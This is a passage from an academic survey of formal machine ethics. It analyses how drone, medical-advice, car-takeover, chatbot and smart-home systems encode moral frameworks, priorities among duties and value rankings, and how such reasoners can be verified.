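| Collateral damage | Fails: the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians | Passes: the harm to the civilians brings about nothing good |
| Proportionality, each for one | Passes: each loss is proportional to the civilians' safety | Passes: the harm is proportional to saving the factory |
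| Proportionality, one for each | Passes: the loss of the drone is proportional to the civilians' safety | Fails: the harm is not proportional to keeping the drone |

The complete set of verdicts is:

| Decision | Utilitarian, fields unranked | Utilitarian, people above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the missile | Undetermined | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
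| Destroy the launcher | Undetermined | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable under each for one, unacceptable under one for each |

The frameworks disagree partly because they evaluate different aspects of a decision. When people are ranked above goods, the utilitarian framework favours blocking the missile because that saves the civilians, while double effect rules out the same decision because of how it saves them.

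### Does the choice of criterion decide a moral question?

The programmer's choice of aggregation criterion determines whether the drone may destroy the launcher under double effect. Few people would guess from the formulas that this technical-looking choice determines whether the drone may let a missile hit civilians.

A proportionality test that compares the harm with each good result separately is hard to defend, because achieving more good can make a decision harder to justify. Destroying the launcher fails this test because harming the civilians is not proportional to keeping the drone. The decision would pass if the factory's safety were the only good result in the model.

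The criterion can also accept a decision because it does more harm. Suppose the drone also knocks down a fence on its way to the launcher. A broken fence is presumably proportional to saving the factory, to reaching the goal and to keeping the drone. Every good then has a harm that is proportional to it, so the decision passes, even though the civilians suffer just as much. Requiring both criteria, an option Bonnemains and colleagues suggested in 2016, would not prevent this, because the decision with the broken fence satisfies both.

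The "each for one" criterion is more sensible because it covers every harm, but it never adds the harms together. If the missile threatened ten groups of civilians, and the harm to each group on its own were proportional to saving the factory, the criterion would permit harming all ten.

The one-for-each rule also lets an option nobody would choose change the utilitarian framework's verdict. Bonnemains and colleagues normally count doing nothing as a decision, but they leave it out of the drone case. Suppose the drone could also stay where it is, which would save neither the civilians nor the factory. Blocking the missile and staying put both leave the factory threatened and the goal unreached. For each of these losses, the rule requires blocking to have some loss that is preferable, and the ranking of fields does not provide one. Blocking is then no longer better than every alternative,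 so it becomes undetermined. The modeller could restore the original verdict by also ranking the losses of goods against one another.

The criterion affects the verdict on destroying the launcher only because of the earlier assumption that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory. That assumption fits badly with the utilitarian framework, which ranks people above goods whatever the size of the harm. The two are formally consistent because preference and proportionality are separate relations. But if the modeller put people first in both frameworks, harm to the civilians would not be proportional to anything gained by destroying the launcher, and double effect would reject both decisions under either criterion.

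One could defend the assumption by arguing that the laws of war, which Bonnemains and colleagues say use double effect, allow some harm to civilians for a sufficiently important military aim. In that case, the absolute ranking of people above goods needs changing. Either way, the frameworks disagree partly because the same modeller entered two conflicting sets of values.

### May a drone sacrifice itself?

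Bonnemains and colleagues object to one of their own results, that double effect forbids self-sacrifice. They ask whether we shouldn't expect an agent or a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. This is a good objection, since most people would probably be glad to lose a drone to save civilians.

The drone has the same problem as the smart home that would not turn on the lights in a fire, because the rule against bad means applies however small the harm. The simplest solution is to stop counting the loss of the drone as bad. Blocking the missile would then satisfy double effect, because the other two losses, the missed goal and the threat to the factory, do not help to save anybody. Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program would probably permit it for a similar reason, since it treats an event as undesirable only if the event violates a right, and a drone has no right to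 life. This solution would still not permit a bodyguard to step in front of a bullet, because the bodyguard's death is clearly bad.

One argument for denying that the drone's destruction is a means would also excuse pushing the man off the footbridge. The argument is that the civilians are safe because the drone stopped the missile, and they would be just as safe if it had somehow survived the impact. Likewise, the man's body stops the trolley, and the five would live even if he survived the collision. A rule that accepted this argument would no longer distinguish the footbridge from the switch.

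It seems better for double effect to make an exception for harm that falls only on the agent. Govindarajulu and colleagues extended the doctrine to handle self-sacrifice. In the drone case, such an exception would make blocking the missile acceptable under double effect. With people ranked above goods, blocking would then satisfy all three frameworks, so the case would no longer be a dilemma by Bonnemains's definition.

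The model cannot apply the exception because it records whether a fact concerns people or goods, but not whose gain or loss it is. Adding this information is feasible, since Bentzen and Lindner's formalisation of Kant specifies whom each consequence affects. It is less clear that the drone itself suffers the loss, since it belongs to an army that wanted to use it to protect a factory.

People may also judge machines by different standards than humans. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues with a variant of the trolley dilemma, in which participants' judgements depended on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot faced the choice. A doctrine developed for people may therefore need changing before it applies to drones, even if it has been formalised faithfully.

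### Where the designer's judgement enters

A set of French recommendations on robotics research, which Ganascia and Tessier co-wrote, advises researchers to discuss the biases in their systems. Bonnemains and colleagues follow this advice and list the places where their model depends on the designer:

- **The facts.** People choose and calibrate a machine's sensors and decide how to interpret the data. They collect data for a purpose, which makes them more likely to notice facts that confirm it. No description of a situation is complete, so somebody also has to select the facts that matter.
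- **What counts as good or bad.** The designer decides which results are positive, and the answer may change in a military context. The designer also labels each decision good, neutral or bad.
- **The consequences.** The designer decides how far into the future to look, which results the agent is responsible for, and whose interests to include. In the drone case, the model considers only direct results and the people and goods in the story.
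- **The rankings.** Preferences between facts and between fields are subjective. Preferring five lives to one might seem questionable if we knew more about the six people.
- **Proportionality.** This depends on common sense, personal convictions and the situation, so nobody can define it once and for all.
- **The aggregation criterion.** The two criteria can give different results, and a designer could use others or combine several.

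The frameworks are also interpretations, since philosophers disagree about exactly what utilitarianism or double effect requires in practice. The models already rely on the assumption that the agent knows what will happen.

Bonnemains and colleagues argue that writing ethics formally does not remove this subjectivity but allows it to be "identified and located more precisely". The drone case supports their claim. The model states that harm to civilians is proportional to saving the factory. Someone who thinks that the drone should not let the missile hit civilians can find and change that statement, and see that double effect then rejects destroying the launcher. The same assumption would be much harder to find in an essay about military ethics. If someone instead labelled the decision to leave the civilians to the missile as bad, both the deontological framework and double effect would reject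 it.

This advantage covers only what the designer has written down. The formulas rank people above goods, but they don't record that the designer left out the option of staying put, or that the factory was already under threat at the start. A reader has to compare the model with the story to notice such omissions. An operator who sees only the verdicts could not find any of these choices and would need the machine to report the assumptions behind each verdict.

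### Recognising a dilemma and combining the verdicts

Bonnemains and colleagues assume that somebody has identified the drone's situation as a dilemma. They say some of their concepts might help a machine recognise dilemmas, but they leave that problem aside. Following their definition of a dilemma, a program could look for situations where each decision is rejected by at least one framework.

If we rank people above goods, the program would correctly identify the drone dilemma, because double effect rules out blocking the missile and the utilitarian framework rules out destroying the launcher. But if we leave the fields unranked and count each as one, no framework rules out destroying the launcher, and the program finds no dilemma. An alarm that alerts the operator to dilemmas would therefore depend on the same choices about ranking and counting as the verdicts do.

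Govindarajulu and colleagues define a moral dilemma as a situation in which every available action has both significantly good and significantly bad consequences. A program based on this definition could recognise the drone dilemma without ranking the fields or choosing an aggregation criterion, but someone would still have to decide which consequences are significant.

Even if the machine recognises the dilemma, it still has to deal with three verdicts that conflict. In 2016 Bonnemains and colleagues drew a diagram in which an agent compares the frameworks' judgements to compute its decision, but they did not specify how. Besides voting, they suggested game theory or methods for decisions with several criteria as possibilities for later work. Suppose we try the simplest kind of vote, in which each framework votes for the decisions it accepts and against those it rejects, and an undetermined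 verdict counts as an abstention:

| | Each for one | One for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People ranked above goods | Tie | Block the missile |
| Fields unranked | Destroy the launcher | Tie |

The table lists every possible outcome, so the vote mostly reproduces the designer's earlier choices. The vote is also slightly unfair because double effect includes the deontological rule, so a decision with a bad label loses two votes.

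Bonnemains and colleagues doubt that ethical considerations fit on a single scale, so they question the claim that a robot could be "more ethical" than a human. They see more promise in a machine that gives its operator arguments for and against each decision, including some from ethical frameworks the operator might not have considered.

Bonnemains returned to the problem of recognising dilemmas in his doctoral thesis, which Tessier and Saurel supervised. ISAE-SUPAERO's *liste soutenances 2019*, a list of thesis defences at the aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, gives its subject as formal ethical reasoning and dilemma identification. According to ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, a proposal for a follow-up thesis, the earlier work provided a formalism for identifying and describing dilemmas and computing judgements. The proposal defines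 a dilemma as a situation in which each decision offends at least one moral value of a human deciding in the robot's place. This definition avoids having to say what a drone values.

The follow-up thesis would develop justifications that a designer or operator could understand, then test them on participants acting as robot operators. ONERA considers justifications especially necessary when frameworks disagree about a decision, or when one framework gives the same verdict on several decisions, and both happen in the drone dilemma. According to the proposal, the designer is responsible for the choice if the robot is fully autonomous, and the operator is responsible if the robot and operator share authority.

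Other researchers have approached dilemmas through machine learning. Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, developed agents that distribute energy in a smart grid, an electricity network that computers help to manage. The agents learn to recognise conflicts between moral values, group dilemmas that have the same solution, and settle them according to each user's preferences. Olivier Boissier, whose team took part in ETHICAA, co-supervised the work.

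*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* explains that the agents keep the moral values separate because, with a single combined score, people might not know that the agent was trading one value for another. The preferences also depend on the situation, so a user can put one value first in some dilemmas and a different one in others. For the drone, this method would let operators put civilians before a factory in some kinds of situation but not others, whereas Bonnemains's ranking of fields applies whatever the size of the harm.

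## Where can priorities among duties come from?

A designer or operator who ranks civilians above a factory needs a reason for the ranking. Horty's default rules settle a conflict only after someone has ordered them, and Bonnemains's ranking of fields is the modeller's assumption. Other researchers have tried to derive priorities from cases judged by experts, arguments about values, or the people a machine affects.

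Lawyers have standing policies for some conflicts. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, lists three: the more recent norm prevails, the one from the higher authority does, or the more specific one does, as with the motorway and the black ice. These policies may not help the shop worker in Joyce's example, whose phone rings while he is serving someone at the till and who has orders to attend to both immediately. They also suit orders better than morality, because nobody enacted a duty like keeping promises, so it has no date or author.

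### Four patients who refuse treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, wanted to give Ross's theory a procedure for deciding between conflicting duties. They had first programmed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which already includes a method of calculation, but rejected it because it could justify killing one person to save five. Ross avoids that result by giving harm more weight than benefit. He leaves most other conflicts to intuition, and Anderson and colleagues feared that people would then give priority to whichever duty suited them.

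The program MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction.

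Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and isn't driven by outside pressure or by things like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1. These restrictions leave only 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, using the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the ethicist on their own team. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

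| Why the patient refuses | Accept | Try again | Right option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Long-standing religious beliefs forbid the antibiotic that would save his life | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| 2. He has heard untrue rumours about a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| 3. He has convinced himself that he is free of cancer, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
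| 4. He is depressed about a large growth on his face, and refuses simple surgery that would transform his life | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

MedEthEx learns from these cases by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. Each row gives a positive example of the form "this option is preferable to that one", and swapping the two options gives a negative example. The program searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one.

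Let n, b and a be the amounts by which option X scores higher than option Y on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that X is preferable to Y if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. `a ≥ 3`
2. `n ≥ −1` and `b ≥ −3` and `a ≥ −1`
3. `n ≥ 1` and `a ≥ −2`
4. `b ≥ 3` and `a ≥ −2`

When a man refuses the antibiotic, accepting his decision scores 4 lower than trying again on nonmaleficence, 4 lower on beneficence and 3 higher on autonomy, so the first condition holds and accepting is preferable. When trying again is compared with accepting, the differences are 4, 4 and −3, and every condition fails because −3 is too low for autonomy. The health worker should therefore let the man refuse, although the man will probably die.

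Now suppose that he has no religious objection and refuses only because a high fever has confused him. This was not a training case. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy, and the differences for trying again become 4, 4 and −2. The third condition now holds for trying again, and no condition holds for accepting. In words, the health worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and either some harm is at stake or the patient would lose a large benefit.

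### How much of the rule came from the ethicists?

In MedEthEx, the agreement of ethicists justifies the priorities among duties. The learned rule records their verdicts and extends them to other cases. Anderson and colleagues compare this to John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which you go back and forth between principles and particular cases until they fit. They say the rule covers the other 14 possible cases and supports Ross's view that harm should carry more weight than lost benefit.

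The second claim needs some caution. Under the third condition, a small harm is enough to justify trying again even if the patient loses no benefit, but none of the four training cases involves harm without lost benefit. If the condition also required some lost benefit, it would still cover the cancer patient and no negative example. The program left that requirement out because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, their implementation is biased toward restricting as few duties as possible. The omission is therefore not evidence for Ross, though an ethicist's judgement of the missing case would be.

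Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the option with the greatest weighted sum. Anderson and colleagues reject this method because they think no set of weights can capture the relationship between the duties. The training cases show why. Let N, B and A be the weights of the three duties, with A greater than zero.

- The cancer patient requires `2N + 2B > 2A`, so N + B must be greater than A.
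- The man who refuses the antibiotic requires `3A > 4N + 4B`, so N + B must be less than three quarters of A.

They cannot both be true. But the result depends on the scale, because a fully autonomous decision scores +2, only one point more than a decision based on a false rumour. If a fully autonomous decision scored +8, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the same answers as the learned rule in all 18 cases. Somebody chose the scale before the learning began, so the priorities come partly from that choice as well as from the ethicists' verdicts.

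### When should a car take over from its driver?

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Its successor builds the list during a conversation with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, used it for several kinds of dilemma, including whether a car's automatic control should take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The program learns in steps:

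1. A driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says that the car should not take over. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so GenEth learns to prefer the option that respects it more.
2. A driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason. The ethicist says that the car should take over, which contradicts the rule so far. GenEth now lets autonomy decide only if the option is not worse for staying in lane, and adds that being better for staying in lane is sufficient by itself.
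3. A driver is speeding to a hospital. The ethicist adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, and says that the car should not take over. The existing rule already gives this answer.
4. A bale of hay lies ahead, and braking suddenly would cause the car behind to crash into the driver's. The ethicist says that the car should take over and that the possible harm is greater than in the previous case, so GenEth widens the scale.

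After two more cases, about a reckless speeder and a pedestrian, the learned principle ranks one option above another if the first is better for staying in lane, avoiding a collision or preventing imminent harm. It also does so if the first is better for keeping to the speed limit and no worse for preventing imminent harm. Better respect for the driver is enough only if the option is no worse for staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit or preventing imminent harm, but, oddly, it may be worse for avoiding a collision.

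This principle fits all six cases, but it does not settle what the car should do when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. If the car takes over and stays in its lane, it will hit the child. Taking over is better for staying in lane, and not taking over is better for preventing harm. Under the principle, either advantage is sufficient by itself. It therefore ranks each option above the other, or at best ranks hitting the child and swerving as equally good.

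Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases does not cover everything a car might face. If an ethicist entered the swerving case, GenEth would correct the condition about lanes, but the car cannot know that the case is missing. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, object to learning from cases because the agent may generalise too much or too little, so nothing guarantees that it will behave ethically. They also complain that such agents reason by similarity and not by deduction, which is unfair to MedEthEx because it uses a theorem prover to apply its rule.

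GenEth can partly handle cases where context matters. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist gives them different verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then explain what matters about the context, either by finding a feature that distinguishes the cases or by saying that a feature is present to a greater degree in one of them. A particularist would reply that the program still treats each feature as something always to maximise or always to minimise. Freedom of choice, for example, usually counts in favour of an act, but it makes a cruel act worse, since we blame people more for cruelty they weren't forced into.

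Anderson and Anderson also argue that machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. They gave five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma, and the ethicists agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 answers. One of the five worked on the project and always agreed. Most of the questions came from cases used in training, so the figure is better evidence of whether other ethicists accept the verdicts than of how well the principles generalise. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was designed for.

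### A chatbot and a delivery robot learn from a trainer

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, applied a similar method to a customer service chatbot. Companies have codes of conduct that require honesty, for example, but such codes rarely say what honesty means in a particular conversation. A trainer therefore gives the program requests and answers, and labels each answer as ethical or unethical. The program learns answer set rules one case at a time:

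1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the program learns the absurdly broad rule `unethical(V) ← answer(V)`, which condemns every answer.
2. The trainer accepts an answer that has evidence behind it. The program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that without the product she will become fat. This exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical.
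4. The trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions but spreads no false belief. The program adds `unethical(V) ← answer(V), spreadFalseBelief(V)`.

Dyoub and colleagues say that manipulating customers through fear or rage is unethical, yet no rule that fits the fourth label can classify an answer as unethical merely because it exploits emotions. Perhaps the trainer had a harmless emotional appeal in mind, but the program uses the same predicate for harmless appeals and exploitation. Since the rules are readable, a person can notice the mistake and correct it, which would be harder with a neural network.

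In both systems, people supply verdicts and the program turns them into rules. *Towards Ethical Machines* leaves the verdicts to a trainer, although it favours having competent judges or a consensus of ethicists determine the rules. A trainer who works for the company selling the slimming product would presumably have some reason to be lenient.

The 2025 thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies the idea to an agent that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Sometimes people stand in its way, and sometimes they fall into the water and will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent is supposed to learn two of Horty's default rules:

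`person on the bridge → do not push them off`
`person in the water → rescue them`

At first the agent doesn't know the second rule, so it continues its delivery while someone drowns. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. If one person is blocking the bridge while another is drowning, the agent may be unable to obey both rules, and feedback from the judge teaches it which has priority. Separate components carry out the duties. For example, a safety mechanism can block any movement that would push a person off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to reach someone in the water.

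This design separates moral learning from the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would get points for deliveries and rescues, and somebody would have to decide how many deliveries a life is worth. In this design, an agent with a duty to rescue interrupts its delivery, however many points the delivery would earn.

The judge's authority justifies the priority, and the thesis suggests that the people with a stake in the system could act as the judge. In the experiments, the judge is a program with fixed rules, so the agent learns priorities that somebody has already written down. According to the thesis, an agent with the right training would arguably reason soundly if it pushed one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would disagree, especially as the person it pushes will also drown without help. The two default rules do not account for how many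 people are in danger or how likely the rescue is to succeed, so a priority learned with one person drowning and one on the bridge would also apply with five on the bridge. The thesis discusses the risk that an agent will learn a priority that fits only the situation it trained in.

### May Hal take Carla's insulin?

Unlike a list of verdicts, an argument includes the reasons for a verdict. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. Roughly, an admissible set is a position that someone could defend in the debate.

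The usual moral example concerns two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without it. Carla has insulin in her house but is not at home to give permission. Consider two arguments:

- **A:** Hal should take the insulin, because it will save his life.
- **B:** Hal should not take the insulin, because it is Carla's property.

A and B attack each other, so {A} and {B} are both admissible and the tie is unresolved, as with the promises to Ann and Bob. Value-based argumentation breaks the tie by attaching a value to each argument and ranking the values. An attack defeats its target unless the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's. A promotes life and B promotes property. If life ranks above property, A defeats B but B does not defeat A, so Hal should take the insulin.

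We can then add a third argument:

- **C:** Hal should not take the insulin, because Carla will die without it.

C also promotes life, so A and C defeat each other, and the ranking no longer decides between them. But suppose we learn that Carla has a month's supply and Hal needs one dose. This fact defeats C, and nothing defeats the fact, so A prevails again.

In the example, the fact about Carla's supply is a reason to reject C whatever anyone's values are, but nothing in the debate justifies ranking life above property. That ranking is an input, like the line about lying and murder in Ganascia's first program. But it ranks general values rather than particular acts, so we can use it again when somebody breaks a window to escape from a fire.

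Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon used value-based argumentation in 2006 for a dilemma about a group of diabetics. As Dyoub and colleagues report, Marek Sergot objected that this representation does not work well and does not scale. He proposed defeasible conditional imperatives instead, which are commands that apply under a condition and allow exceptions, and he implemented them in answer set programming. For Hal and Carla, the commands might look like this, with later ones taking priority over earlier ones:

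1. If something belongs to another person, do not take it.
2. If you will die without something, take it.
3. If another person will die without it, do not take it from them.

A further command, to replace what you have taken, would not conflict with any of these. It would be the kind of duty Chisholm described, which applies after you have broken another.

With ten diabetics instead of two, we need an argument for each person who might take insulin from each other person, plus the attacks among these arguments. The commands stay the same, because they apply to anyone who meets their conditions, and the solver finds which ones conflict. Some of this advantage would disappear if a program generated the arguments from general rules. Sergot's method also needs an order of priority, and the order in the list is no better justified than the ranking of life above property.

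### Weighing the facts and not the principles

In value-based argumentation, an attack either succeeds or fails, although a slight risk of death seems a weaker reason than near-certain death. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) add numerical weights in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*. They deliberately give ethical principles no weights in advance and instead weight the facts of the case. A person then uses the resulting scores to choose between the possible solutions.

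Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The principles are assumptions, which the program may accept or give up. An argument derives a conclusion from assumptions and facts, and attacks an assumption if it derives the assumption's contrary. The main rules, slightly reworded, are:

1. `give ← risk, beneficence`
2. `withhold ← refusal, autonomy`
3. `against_autonomy ← give, refusal`
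4. `against_beneficence ← withhold, risk`

Without weights, there are two solutions. The robot can either accept beneficence and give the medication, which goes against autonomy, or accept autonomy and withhold it, which goes against beneficence. If the patient had not refused, the robot could accept both principles and give the medication.

Baldi and colleagues then give the risk a weight of 7 and the patient's refusal a weight of 9. A conclusion takes the lowest weight of anything used to derive it, so `give` has a weight of 7 and `withhold` a weight of 9. Both attacks have a weight of 7, because each depends on the risk. The user can set a budget, which is the weight of the strongest attack that the program may ignore. With a budget of 7 or more, there is a third solution, in which the robot accepts both principles and both gives and withholds the medication. The program does not specify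 how the robot could do both, but the budget indicates how serious a conflict the user would have to ignore.

Baldi and colleagues say that the result slightly favours withholding the medication, because 9 is greater than 7, and that a human operator could override this. The comparison treats autonomy and beneficence as equally important, even though it seems to avoid ranking them. One number measures how firmly the patient refuses and the other measures how much danger she is in. Comparing them directly requires the moral judgement that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of danger.

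The recommendation is also sensitive to the assumed risk. Baldi and colleagues first describe a patient with a severe condition and reduced mental capacity whose risk is 95 per cent, and later assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with the same condition and reduced capacity. If they had kept the first figure, the danger would have outweighed the refusal, and the comparison would have favoured giving the medication.

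Reduced mental capacity increases the risk in this model but does not reduce the weight of the refusal. MedEthEx would treat the same refusal as not fully autonomous and advise trying again to persuade the patient. Baldi and colleagues begin by asking whether their robot should try to persuade her, but their rules only allow it to give or withhold the medication.

### Agents that judge themselves and one another

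Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, whose teams took part in ETHICAA, start with the fact that people hold different moral views. Their agents keep a theory of the good, which says what is moral or immoral, separate from a theory of the right, which says what to do when morality conflicts with desires or with itself. An agent reaches a judgement in this order:

1. It forms beliefs about the situation and identifies its desires.
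2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It uses its values and moral rules to find the moral actions. A value needs a description of what supports it. For example, giving something to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule then says that generosity is good.
4. It tests the actions against several ethical principles.
5. It uses an order of preference among those principles to select the right action.

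They apply this to the murderer at the door, and unlike Ganascia they let the agent refuse to answer. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. It knows three principles:

| Action | Do what a desire or moral rule supports | Avoid what a moral rule forbids | Double effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Lie | Passes | Fails | Fails |
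| Refuse to answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent ranks double effect first, then avoiding what is forbidden, then doing what a desire or rule supports. It compares the actions by the most important principle and uses the others to break ties. It rules out lying first, then telling the truth, so it refuses to answer.

The order of the principles makes no difference here, because refusing to answer passes every test. Without that option, the order still makes no difference. Telling the truth passes double effect as well as every test that lying passes, so the agent betrays its friend whichever principle it ranks first. The table also leaves out the murderer's threat to kill anyone who does not cooperate, which means that refusing to answer could be fatal.

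The order does matter in Cointe and colleagues' other example, which they programmed with Robin Hood as the agent. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he considers it moral to be generous to the poor. His first principle requires an action he both desires and considers moral, but no available action is both. Only giving to Paul, who is poor, satisfies his second principle, so he gives to Paul. Courting Marian and stealing from the rich satisfy his third. If we swapped the second and third principles, he would court Marian or steal from the rich instead.

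An agent can also use this procedure to judge others, with more or less information about them. For example, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin judges the gift unethical because he believes that Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and would have given to Paul himself. But Little John believes that Peter is the poor one. If Robin repeats the procedure with Little John's beliefs in place of his own, he judges the gift ethical. With full information, Robin could also use Little John's moral rules and order of principles to check whether Little John met his own standards.

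This is a useful way to separate moral disagreement from disagreement about facts. But it is too strict when Robin relies on his own beliefs, because the program classifies any action he would not have selected as unethical. If Little John had done nothing, Robin would have condemned him for that too.

The order of principles records an agent's ethical outlook but does not justify it. Cointe and colleagues don't claim that it does, since they want agents to be able to represent and compare different outlooks. Two agents could use the model to discover that one puts duty before desire and the other does the opposite, but the model would not help them decide which is right.

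### Who gets a say in calling the police?

When several people have a legitimate interest in what a machine does, one person's ordering of principles is not enough. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) propose giving a machine a moral council to which each stakeholder contributes norms. If the stakeholders unanimously consider an action ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, it has to combine their recommendations.

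In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana in a bedroom. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Their norms and the home's observations produce five arguments:

- **Parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the home should tell the parents. Once the parents know, it should not call the police.
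- **Manufacturer:** the home should be good to its customers, so it should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the home should call the police.
- **Child:** if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that smoking it is illegal.
- **Observation:** the child is smoking for fun.

The procedure then has two steps. The first finds the largest admissible sets of arguments without using values. The observation defeats the child's argument, which leaves two sets, both containing the observation. One also contains the legal argument, and the other also contains the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments.

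If the marijuana really were medical, the child's argument would defeat the legal one at this step, and the home would not call the police, however important anyone considered the law. Liao and colleagues' method works best in disputes like this, where one stakeholder's argument depends on a claim that another can show to be false.

The second step compares the values behind the remaining sets. In standard value-based argumentation, the ranking determines which individual attacks succeed, as with Hal and Carla, but here it only chooses between complete sets. Liao and colleagues rank the values as follows, from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to consumers, and health. They offer two ways of comparing sets:

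- **Democratic:** one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has a value that is at least as important. The set with the legal argument wins because legality ranks above everything else, so the home calls the police.
- **Elitist:** one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that none of its own values ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

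The democratic test is the same as Bonnemains's "one for each" criterion, which he and his colleagues called elitist. As in the drone dilemma, a choice that looks purely technical determines what happens to someone.

Liao and colleagues say they do not want a machine that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes above regulators' guidelines. Yet their example comes close to always putting the law first. When legality ranks highest, any set that includes it beats any set without it in the democratic comparison, however many other values the losing set contains. They call the result an agreement, but the parents have not agreed to anything, and their home calls the police on their child over the objections of two of the three stakeholders.

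The council gives some justification for the norms, because each comes from somebody with a right to contribute it. Parents have authority over how to deal with a child's bad behaviour, and a legislature has authority to make laws. The home can also explain its decision by giving the winning argument and saying how it dealt with the objections. But the ranking of the values, which decides the case, comes from none of the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues assume that a system of values is given. They suggest that later versions could take account of how many stakeholders support each set and how important each stakeholder is. The police would not be involved if the decision followed a simple count, but someone would first have to decide whether the law should have only one vote.

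## What can be proved or tested about a formal moral reasoner?

Someone could prove that Liao and colleagues' smart home always applies its ranking of values correctly, and you could still think that it should not call the police about a teenager. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the program follow its stated principles? The smart home does if it always acts on the set of arguments that its ranking favours.
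- Do the principles capture the moral theory or idea behind them? For the smart home, the idea is an agreement among the stakeholders.
- Are the verdicts right?

Whether a program models a moral theory faithfully is a separate question from whether its verdicts are right. For example, a program that tells a murderer where your friend is hiding may be a faithful model of Kant's ethics, although most people would call its verdict wrong.

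Dennis and Fisher relate these questions to the engineers' distinction between verification, which checks that the system was built correctly, and validation, which checks that it was the correct system to build. Some researchers hope that validation is complete once the people concerned have read and approved the principles. Dennis and Fisher disagree because of their own smart home that would not evacuate people. Its model was short and easy to put into plain English, but they think many readers would not have noticed that the lights would prevent an evacuation. They therefore also tried to verify that the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. This requirement does not mention double effect, so it can expose a fault in how they wrote the doctrine down.

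### Checking every case

Testing a program means running it on some cases and checking the results. A test with a fire at noon could easily have missed the fault in the smart home, because people don't need the lights to see in daylight. Formal verification is meant to cover every case.

In theorem proving, we describe the system in logical formulas and derive the property we want from them, as Singh did for Kant's test. In model checking, a program checks the property in every state the system can reach. Suppose a crossing has two traffic lights, each either red or green, and we want to check that they are never green together. The model checker starts with both lights red, follows every change the controller allows, and looks for a path to a state where both are green. If it finds one, it outputs the path, so the engineer can see how the failure would happen.

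The model is usually written separately from the real program, so it may leave out a mistake in the program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an alternative: checking all executions of the program itself. The tool Agent Java PathFinder does this for BDI agents. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), it checks the same code that the agent will later run, and does not slow the agent down because the checking is done in advance.

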